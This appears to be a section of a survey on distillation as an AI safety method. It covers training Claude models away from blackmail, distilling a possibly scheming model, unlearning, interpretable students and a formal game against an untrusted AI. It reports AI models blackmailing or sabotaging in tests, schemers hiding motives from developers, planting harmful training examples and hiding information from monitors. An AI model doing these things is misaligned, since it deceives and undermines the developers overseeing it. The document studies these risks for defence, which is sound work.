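Anthropic has measured how much it helps to have rules in the prompt while the model writes its training data. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They compared several ways of producing those responses:

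| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behavior in three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Responses that passed a filter for good behavior | 15% |
| The same, but written with extra instructions that the researchers then removed | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

Both kinds of response showed an assistant doing the right thing. The extra instructions made the assistant more likely to explain its decision in terms of ethics and values, and Kutasov and colleagues think these explanations caused the difference in results. This is good evidence that a student can become safer than the model that wrote its data, and more evidence that filtering for good behavior leaves much of the problem unsolved.

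However, the scenarios were very similar to the tests, and the model's behavior didn't improve much outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Training directly on a test can therefore hide a problem from developers who use the same test to look for it.

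Kutasov and colleagues got better results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The important step was having Claude rewrite each response with access to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

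### Keeping a suspect model's skills

These methods work when the teacher follows good instructions. The Redwood Research proposal deals with a teacher that may be working against its developers. It would train a more trustworthy model, usually the original base model, on filtered, mostly honest work from the suspect model, to transfer its skills without its motives.

Redwood Research thinks that base models not much stronger than today's are unlikely to have hidden aims. Developers would choose tasks that together require every skill the student needs. They would run a cheap AI check on all of the suspect model's work and examine anything it flags more carefully, perhaps with human reviewers.

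Besides the freedom to choose the data, Redwood Research sees a more speculative reason for hope, which is that the student may only learn to predict what the suspect model would do, without adopting its aims. The training examples might fit several kinds of schemer, and the student might imitate different ones on different occasions. These schemers wouldn't share a plan, and some would be clumsy enough for developers to catch.

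Developers could then try to train the student to stop imitating the suspect model. Redwood Research suggests labeling the suspect model's work "Potentially misaligned AI" in the training data and adding work by a weaker but trustworthy model, labeled "Fully aligned AI". A small amount of reinforcement learning under the "Fully aligned AI" label might then make the student more skilled while keeping it honest. But if the suspect model is a schemer, the most skilled behavior the student knows is a schemer's, so rewarding skill could bring back the scheming. The student might also copy the suspect model closely enough to reproduce its rare failures.

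The plan also has the three weaknesses mentioned earlier: bad examples may get past the filter, harmless ones may reveal too much about the suspect model, and capable models may tend to become schemers whatever examples they learn from. Redwood Research thinks the third problem might be almost hopeless. Safety research would be especially hard to filter, because the student may need examples of it to keep that skill, and sabotage in research is hard to spot. The suspect model might also plant harmful examples on purpose.

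The plan could also become harder to carry out if models change how they reason. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text, which a student can imitate. If future models reason mainly in internal numbers that nobody can read, their outputs will contain less of what the student needs to learn.

Questioning the student during training could help only with bad examples the filter missed. It would work only if there is a period when the student already understands the sabotage but still answers honestly.

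Developers could lengthen that period by putting the most suspicious examples last. They could also train the student to be honest about examples it has only just come to understand. When they question it about those examples, they could use a format very different from the training data, so that it is less likely to answer as the suspect model would.

Even an honest student might just say what it expects a person to believe, and its accusation alone probably wouldn't convince skeptics. The student would help most by pointing to specific examples that people could then see were harmful.

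### Testing the plan on misaligned models

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested the filter on the kind of cheating that worries Redwood Research. Removing the episodes in which a model had cheated did not prevent misalignment in a model trained on the rest, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). A filter can miss subtle cheating, and honest-looking work can also pass on traits, so this result alone doesn't identify the cause. Under Redwood Research's plan, developers would first train the suspect model to work honestly on the chosen tasks, but this extra safeguard still needs to be tested.

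Askin and colleagues ran their own experiments with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice, after which the models also gave harmful answers on other subjects. The students were copies of the original, well-behaved models. They trained on 240 harmless prompts, with filters to remove any harmful text from the teachers' answers. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful but coherent answers:

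| Model | Misaligned teacher | Student of its text | Student of its full probabilities | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The students were safer than their teachers, but they had started out aligned, and training on clean data had made them much less so. On-policy training transferred more misalignment than training on the teacher's text, even though the on-policy students trained only on their own writing. Removing harmful passages from that writing made no clear difference, presumably because the misalignment was transferred through the teacher's scores.

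The choice of tasks mattered more. In a related test with Llama, the teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. Students trained on the teachers' text for the 240 general prompts gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for students trained on about six times as many examples of the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. Askin and colleagues suggest that a teacher has fewer chances to express its misalignment when solving mathematics problems.

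This partly supports the plan. Developers who only need a student that is good at mathematics could avoid much of the teacher's misalignment by distilling on mathematics alone, and training on text rather than probabilities would also help. But a student that has to give advice or judge research needs the kind of examples that transferred the most misalignment.

The reverse experiment worked much better. Askin and colleagues took misaligned students and trained them with an aligned teacher, the original model before the harmful fine-tuning. One version used harmless training text, and another used the same harmful text that had made the students misaligned.

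| Model | Misaligned student | After training on harmless text | After training on harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The harmful text could help because the students learned the teacher's full probabilities. At each point in a harmful answer, the aligned teacher gives high probability to better continuations, and the student learns to do the same. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of the student's change and the data determines its size.

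They suggest that alignment was easier to restore than to remove because the models had already had extensive safety training. The harmful fine-tuning had also been brief, and the teacher was the student's own former self, so there was little to undo. A model that had developed hidden aims over a long course of reinforcement learning might be much harder to correct.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the students kept skills they had gained since the original model. When Li and colleagues distilled an earlier checkpoint into a model that had improved at mathematics, the improvement almost disappeared. If an aligned teacher already had all the skills the developers needed, they could use that teacher instead. The method is most useful if it can restore good behavior on general prompts while preserving a new skill. Thinking Machines did this when it restored instruction following and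 preserved knowledge of company documents.

All these figures are average rates of visibly harmful answers. A scheming model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test would score close to zero both before and after realignment.

### Removing a dangerous skill

Developers may also want to release a model that can't help anyone build a weapon. Unlearning methods train a model to perform badly at one skill while staying good at everything else. They usually suppress the skill rather than remove it, and a few steps of fine-tuning on relevant examples bring it back.

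Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs reveal little about this. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the first model to match the second's probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the English model in the same way.

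Next, they fine-tuned all three on Korean. The model that had once been trained on Korean relearned it quickly. The new network learned it about as slowly as the English model, which had never been trained on it. So two students of the same teacher had nearly the same outputs, but one still had most of its Korean ability in its weights, which comparing their outputs would not have revealed.

In practice, developers don't have a teacher that never learned the skill. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress it, then distilled the resulting model into a new network. In one test, they removed multiplication and division from a small model but tried to keep addition and subtraction. With the best unlearning method, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The distilled copy behaved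 like its teacher but took much longer to relearn multiplication and division.

The researchers tested this with a relearning attack, which is fine-tuning on examples of the missing skill. They ran each attack for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and reported the result that was best for the attacker. For Korean, the attacker used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original training data. The results therefore show that the skill is hard to recover, though anyone with enough data could still teach the model Korean.

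Distilling into a completely new network costs about as much as training one from scratch. To save compute, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the original weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Nothing changes if α = 0, and the student starts from random weights if α and β are both 1. The suppressed model then teaches the damaged one until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills worth keeping, or has trained once on all the original data.

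More damage made the skill harder to relearn, but also took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% of the computation used to train that model, and people had to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of all of it.

The evidence is weaker for realistic dangers. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They shrank each weight by a quarter and added no noise. The model resisted seven kinds of relearning attack better than after unlearning alone, but its score on MMLU's exam questions was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

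Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could afford to train on more. If it already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run, unlearning the dangerous skill first would add little to the cost.

### Why a motive is harder to remove

This method works because a student has to learn a skill from somewhere, and a teacher that gives useless answers in Korean doesn't pass on the language's thousands of words and rules. A motive may take much less information to pass on. Lists of numbers were enough to give students part of a preference for owls, and a capable student that wants to deceive people can work out how from its general knowledge.

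Developers can name the skill they want to remove and collect examples of it, but they may not know whether a model has a hidden motive, or what it is. Even if they knew, the motive could influence the model's work on every task, so there might be no separate set of outputs to suppress.

To check whether a skill is gone, developers can try as hard as possible to bring it back and compare the result with a model that never had it. The same test wouldn't show whether a student was already scheming, because successfully training it to scheme would show only that it can learn to. A schemer might also hide its motive when developers try to draw it out.

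Only partly damaging the weights is also riskier when the problem is the model's motive. Redwood Research excludes methods that start the student from parts of the suspect model's network, because such methods lose many of the safety benefits of learning only from outputs. In the Gemma 2 experiment, the student began with three quarters of every original weight. A new network or an older base model would be a safer starting point, but developers would lose the compute savings.

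Redwood Research suggests defending against bad motives indirectly, by controlling which skills the student learns. Developers could distil a model with very little knowledge of AI or of the methods used to control it, which would make it harder for the model to plan against them. They could also teach it false information on these subjects. But the student might infer the missing knowledge from the teacher's behavior, and a scheming teacher could hide the information in its answers.

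## Can people read and check a distilled model?

Someone still has to check a student that is meant to be safer than its teacher. If the student is a decision tree or a short program, people or software can follow its steps one by one, but a smaller ordinary network still leaves them with millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Inspectors may also take a single mechanism out of a network, such as the part that closes quotation marks, and check only that. So far, researchers have proved useful properties mainly for trees, programs and very small networks.

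### Copying a game player into a decision tree

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action to take. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled neural networks that play simple games into such trees, then proved properties of the trees. Their method, VIPER, resembles on-policy distillation:

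1. Let the teacher play several games, and record each state of the game with the action the teacher took.
2. Train a tree to predict those actions.
3. Let the tree play, and record which action the teacher would have taken in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new tree on the whole collection, and go back to step 3. After many rounds, keep the best tree.

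VIPER also concentrates training on states where a mistake is costly. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the player takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher, and let V(s) be the total if it follows the teacher throughout. The method samples each recorded state in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by how many points the worst action would lose. If the ball is far away and the worst move loses 0.1 points, the state gets a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move loses a whole point, the state appears ten times as often in the training data. More of the tree's questions can then cover the states where a bad move loses the most points. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967.

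| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Teacher's score | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How much the inputs can change at five chosen states before the action changes |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses (after a repair) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, in simplified physics |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

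The toy Pong result is the most impressive because it covers games of any length. In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and a paddle has to stop a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The tree divides the possible states into regions and takes one action in each. The rules are simple enough that, within a region, the next state is a linear function of the current one.

The researchers could therefore write the statement "the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps" as a set of linear inequalities. They used Z3, a program that solves such problems, to search for a solution. If no solution exists, the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from its new position, so the player never loses.

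Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers traced the problem to one region where the tree took a bad action, and added a question at the top of the tree to correct that action. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network didn't lose from that starting position, so the fault came from imperfect copying. Ordinary play had not revealed the problem because the tree scored perfectly there. But the proof covers only the tree, and Bastani and colleagues had no way to find out whether the network had faults of its own.

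The proof also required exact rules for the game and a precise definition of losing. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no mathematical model of the game, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They could only measure its robustness, which took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

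High scores didn't guarantee stability either. In a second version of the pole task, the network and the tree both scored perfectly, but neither reliably brought the pole back to rest. The researchers had to distil a different teacher, a classical controller designed for stability, to get a tree they could prove stable near the upright position.

Software can check a decision tree that is too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deep trees have an explicit rule behind each action, but that people can't work through the rules.

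Finding a good tree is also hard in general, even for a computer. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents a faster algorithm that uses the teacher's internal structure as well as its outputs. Access to a teacher's internals can therefore help developers produce a readable student as well as inspect the teacher.

### Programs and soft trees

A readable student can also be a short computer program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for programs that imitate it. They supplied a template in which the program chooses between standard controllers based on sensor readings, and the search filled in the conditions and numbers. As in VIPER, the network also labeled situations that the program got into. Without this step, the search found no program that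 could finish a lap.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only 2 of the car's 29 sensors, and an engineer could understand it in a few minutes. If the car is almost exactly on the center line of the track, the program sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise to 0.40. It then adjusts the acceleration according to how far the engine speed is from the target, how far it has been recently, and how fast it is changing.

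*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a model between a decision tree and a neural network. At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of all the input values and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, the tree can learn from the teacher's soft targets by ordinary gradient training.

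| Task | Readable model without a teacher | Distilled readable model | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track (program) | 127.1 s | 61.6 s | 54.3 s |
| Lap time, harder track (program) | Did not finish | 158.9 s | 109.7 s |
| Handwritten digits (soft tree) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Capital letters (soft tree) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher helped in every case, but the students lost much of its ability. The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. The digit tree made about four times as many errors as its teacher. The soft trees recovered 49% of the teacher's advantage on digits and 17% on letters.

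However, when the researchers tested the drivers on four unfamiliar tracks, the programs finished every race, while the networks crashed on all four tracks. The programs also steered more smoothly. The template seems to have kept them from learning quirks of the training tracks, so a simpler student can sometimes be more reliable as well as easier to read.

Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties of the programs, none of which rules out a crash. They showed that if the engine-speed readings have been nearly constant, the acceleration command can't change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but the simulator already enforces tighter ones.

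One decision by the soft tree is easier to read than the whole tree. To see why the digit tree gave an answer, a person can look at the eight weighted sums on the path to its leaf, each displayed as an image. The whole tree has 255 such images, with about 200,000 weights in total. Frosst and Hinton could make the tree slightly more accurate by averaging over all its leaves, but explaining each answer would then involve all 255 images. They did not prove any properties of the tree.

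### Certifying one mechanism in a language model

Nobody has converted a capable language model into a readable tree or program. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) certified one small mechanism in a model about the size of GPT-2. The mechanism determines whether quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark.

Somani first looked for circuits that the model had learned by itself. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on all the examples used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit was right on 255 of 256. In a third test, the only circuit Somani found that was right on all 512 prompts kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was hardly simpler than the model. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections failed on one prompt in 512.

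Somani concluded that "we must build the object we can verify", and modified the model in four steps:

1. Remove the steps that rescale the activations, because they are difficult to handle in proofs. The model's loss rose by only 0.0087.
2. Replace two attention heads with short programs, which use the identity and position of each token to decide where to look.
3. Train only the weights that carry information into and out of these programs, and freeze all the others.
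4. Search for the circuit again. One of the two program heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections.

Somani calls this verified distillation. The certificate covers 1,280 listed prompts. On each one, the circuit ranks the correct quotation mark above the other one. Changing irrelevant parts of the text doesn't affect this ranking, as long as the result is also a listed prompt. Removing any of the three connections changes the answer on 640 of the prompts. Shifting each final activation by up to 0.01 never changes the answer.

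Anyone could confirm the 1,280 answers by running the circuit. The guarantee about shifted activations adds more because it covers infinitely many small changes, which can't all be tested.

The certificate covers only the listed prompts, and a solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. It also covers only the two quotation mark tokens, so the full model might write something else.

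It also doesn't describe how the full model closes quotations. When Somani switched off both program heads, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it had other ways of doing the task. An inspector could fully understand the certified circuit and still not know how the model gets most of its answers right. If one of those other methods went wrong on rare inputs, the certificate would not reveal it.

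### What other certificates cover

Some certificates only record measurements. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) re-implements each layer of a language model separately and records how closely the new layer's outputs match the original's on a set of prompts. The new version uses the original weights, so it is no simpler than the original, and the only errors are small numerical differences. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the larger of two prompt sets had ten prompts totaling 251 tokens.

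Other people can use the certificate to repeat the measurements and confirm that the files haven't changed. It doesn't cover new prompts or explain what the weights do.

Andric also proved a theorem about how the errors add up. If εᵢ is the largest error in layer i on any input, and Lⱼ is the most that layer j can amplify a difference, the total error is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last

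For the layers Andric analyzed, the upper limits on L ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even at 100,000 per layer, an error in the first of TinyLlama's 22 layers could in theory grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁵. The largest error in the tests was about 2. The theorem is correct, but limits this loose provide no useful assurance. It also assumes that each εᵢ holds for every input, while Andric measured the errors only on the chosen prompts.

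Much stronger certificates exist for small networks that follow an exact rule. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language descriptions, without any training data. They certified 12 of 15 networks as correct on every input of a stated kind. One network checks whether 16-digit card numbers are valid, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ of them. The proof takes a tenth of a second because the network can be in only 145 internal states as it adds up the digits.

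The certificates also exposed faults and limits. A network that finds the day of the week was one day off on every date because the language model had supplied the wrong value for a constant. Another network, which finds shortest paths, had passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but the analysis showed that it fails for any distance above 4,096.

Networks trained on examples can sometimes get equally strong certificates. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small circuits on rules such as "has a father", then extracted a logical formula from each circuit. A circuit passed if software could prove that its formula was equivalent to the intended rule for families or graphs of any size. On the main tasks, 74 of 100 attempts passed. For the "sister" relation, 6 of 10 circuits made no errors in testing, but only one passed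 the proof.

Neither project distils a teacher, but their certificates are relevant to distilled models. They compare a network directly with the intended function, so nobody has to trust a teacher. This is possible because the researchers could write down the whole intended function in advance, which nobody can do for "give good advice" or "never deceive anyone". The certificates also would not reveal a mistake in the written function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network that correctly follows an outdated tax schedule would be certified as easily as one that follows the current schedule.

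### Language models with most weights set to zero

Researchers can also try to make the network itself easier to read. In an ordinary network, most neurons connect to a large part of the model, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

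For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need by fixing each part's activity at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quotations with only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Somani's certified circuit has the same overall structure.

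The evidence for these circuits is experimental and comes with no certificate. A circuit does its task when the rest of the model is switched off, and the model does badly when only the circuit is switched off. But a circuit that works in isolation might behave differently inside the full model. A 2026 critique listed in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) warns in its title that the circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues agree that their method is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require stricter tests.

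To study an ordinary model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. The sparse model learned to match the ordinary model's activations and to give the same predictions when they ran part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other. This is a form of distillation in which the student copies the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its final outputs.

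The researchers tested the link by changing the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark. When they applied this change to the ordinary model through the bridge, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The models had only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. The tests suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in corresponding places, but the sparse model could still lack a counterpart to a harmful mechanism in the ordinary one.

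### Is a smaller model easier to inspect?

Smaller decision trees are easier to read and check. A person can understand the 3-node tree at a glance. Measuring the robustness of VIPER's 769-node tree took under three seconds per state, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree that plays equally well.

A larger neural network can be easier to read than a smaller one. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, it became better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller. A larger model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron is less likely to serve several purposes. Ordinary distillation instead fits the teacher's behavior into fewer parts. In DistilGPT2, for example, one block seems to do the work of two in GPT-2.

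Circuit size is also only a rough measure of how well people understand a model. A better test is whether inspecting the model teaches people something they didn't already know. The best example comes from one of the sparse models, which had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers read the circuit and found that the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text.

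The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to predict two ways to fool the model. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long list would dilute the average and make it close a nested list only once. Both attacks worked, and the long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability that the researchers hadn't read.

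However, the researchers studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The parts of the bracket circuit they described used 6 channels but had 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers doubted they could have traced the circuit without knowing which task to look for, and someone searching for an unknown fault wouldn't know that.

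Software has done well in narrower tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights in their networks to see which faults their methods would catch. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong on some input, while the certificates caught all 567. Somani proposed a simple program to explain a quotation circuit. The program agreed with the circuit on every example in the data set, but a solver found a three-token input on which they differed.

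Tools can also find some hidden traits in larger networks. For example, Amjith and colleagues used a "weight lens" to detect preferences in students' weights. But none of these studies tested whether people find an unknown fault more often in a distilled language model than in its teacher. So there is good evidence that a tree or a sparse circuit can be easier to inspect, but very little evidence that an ordinary small student is.

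### Inspecting today's large models

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. One is Google DeepMind's, which described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team used to pursue ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works directly on practical safety problems and judges its progress by experiments.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. For years, its main goal had been to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

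One reason for the change is that inspectors can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so readers of its text see less of how it solves them. The team also needs to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

Some of the team's tools translate a model's internal activity into text. For example, the "J-lens" lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a newer version that filters out noisy signals and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

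Lindsey thinks that as models write out less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that examine their internal activity directly. Such monitors could flag a suspicious thought when it occurs, which would help people catch and investigate bad behavior. But certifying a student would require evidence of how it would behave on inputs nobody has run it on, and a translation of what it is thinking now doesn't provide that.

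These tools also work directly on large models. If they keep improving, developers may have less reason to distil a model just to make it readable. A student would then be worth inspecting mainly for other reasons, such as its carefully chosen training data.

### Simple enough to check, capable enough to matter

For some jobs, a readable student is good enough. A short program might control a pump or keep a machine balanced, and engineers could accept a small loss of performance in return for a proof of safety. Distillation can be a practical way to get such a verified controller if the engineers can state the safety property and model the machine accurately.

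Language models are useful for so many things because they handle tasks that nobody can fully specify, and readable methods are far from matching them. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability, and Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown too much. OpenAI's researchers see ways to make sparse models more efficient, but expect them to remain too inefficient for the most capable models.

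Researchers have had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the smallest R1 student has 1.5 billion parameters, and it still had little knowledge of science. More computing power might not solve the problem, because capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

A possible compromise is to make only the most important behavior readable. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to connect a sparse model to a large one on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Developers would keep using the large model and inspect the sparse one for evidence about it. That would avoid most of the loss in capability, but the evidence would be only as reliable as the match between the two models, and that match would also have to hold on inputs the developers hadn't thought to include.

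## What can be proved about a copy built by an untrusted AI?

Nobody can read a large copy completely or test it on every input, and the AI that built it may be hostile. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* (Westover, 2025) is the most direct formal treatment of this problem. It models the problem as a mathematical game and proves that people can win under strong assumptions.

### The game

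Each input is a string of n zeros and ones, and each answer is 0 or 1, which might stand for "safe" or "unsafe".

1. Nature picks a reference function g, which gives the right answer to every input. It also picks one random input, x\*, on which a wrong answer would be catastrophic. The person knows neither.
2. The AI supplies a copy, f, that is supposed to compute the same function.
3. For a limited time, the person can examine f's internals, query g and question the AI.
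4. The person then deploys f and can no longer query g. For each new input, they decide whether to flag it, with a little help from the AI.

The person must meet two conditions. If f equals g and the AI was honest throughout, they may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f is wrong on x\*, they must flag x\*. Without the first condition, they could meet the second by flagging every input, which would make the copy useless. The two conditions are a version of Christiano's standard that a student do well on average and never fail catastrophically, and g could be the human-AI team in his scheme.

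The game is hard because the AI may know x\* when it builds f. It could then make f wrong on x\* and right everywhere else. For example, a hostile AI could make f fail only on a random password that won't turn up until after deployment. If the AI didn't know x\*, ordinary random testing would be enough, because a copy that passed many tests would very probably be right on a random x\* too.

Westover proves that the person can win with probability above 98% if n is large enough and g belongs to a known class of functions. Each function in the class must be quick to compute and take at most n² bits to write down.

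### The proof

The person queries g on n³ random inputs and records the answers. Let B be the set of all functions in the class, including g, that fit every answer. The proof shows that nearly all functions in B agree with g on nearly all inputs. So when a new input arrives, the person asks the AI to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B agree with f on it, and flags the input if the AI can't.

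A function that is wrong on at least 1/n of all inputs has at most a 1 − 1/n chance of fitting one random answer. The class has at most 2 to the power n² functions, so the chance that any function this bad ends up in B is at most

2^(n²) · (1 − 1/n)^(n³)

With n = 10, there are 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) and 1,000 queries. The probability that any given bad function fits all the answers is about 2 in 10⁴⁶, and the probability that at least one bad function does is about 2 in 10¹⁶.

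The 1% limit on flags is harder to guarantee. Each function in B is now wrong on less than 1/n of inputs, so the fraction of B that is wrong, averaged over all inputs, is less than 1/n. Inputs on which more than 1% of B is wrong can therefore make up at most 100/n of all inputs, because otherwise the average would exceed 1/n.

| n | Functions in the class | Queries to g | Guaranteed limit on flagged inputs |
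|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 | None |
| 1,000 | 2 to the power 1 million | 1 billion | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2 to the power 100 million | 10¹² | 1% |

The proof therefore guarantees the 1% limit only once n reaches 10,000, which takes a trillion queries. At n = 10 there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so the person could query g on all of them.

The same bound applies to x\*. Because x\* is random, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99% of B agrees with g on x\*. In that case, if f is wrong on x\*, at most 1% of B agrees with f, and the AI would have to prove the false claim that more than 99% does.

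### Proofs from a liar

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's random questions. An honest prover can succeed if the claim is true, but a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.

The AI first has to prove how many functions B contains. A theorem, IP = PSPACE, guarantees an interactive proof for any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the functions in B qualifies, because a computer can go through them one at a time and keep a running total.

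For each new input, Westover uses a method by Goldwasser and Sipser. If B contains a million functions, the person picks a random rule that sorts functions into a million bins and names one bin. The AI has to produce a function from that bin that fits all of g's recorded answers and agrees with f on the new input. The person can quickly check that the function meets these conditions.

If 990,000 functions qualify, the chance that the bin contains at least one of them is about 63%. If 10,000 qualify, the chance is about 1%. Over 20 rounds, an honest AI will succeed about 12 or 13 times, and a lying one usually not at all. The person can also send the random choices in advance, so that the AI only needs to read each input and write a proof.

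None of this relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

### What the theorem assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that x\* is random. Suppose each function in the class answers "unsafe" on exactly one input and "safe" on all others. The person's queries to g would almost certainly all return "safe", so B would contain nearly the whole class. Nearly all functions in B would then answer "safe" on any given input, including the one where g answers "unsafe", so a copy that wrongly answers "safe" there would go undetected.

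A random x\* would almost never be that exception. But real catastrophes may well come from exceptions, such as an exotic weapon that ignites the atmosphere when ordinary weapons don't. Westover lists the case where the AI chooses x\* as an unsolved problem.

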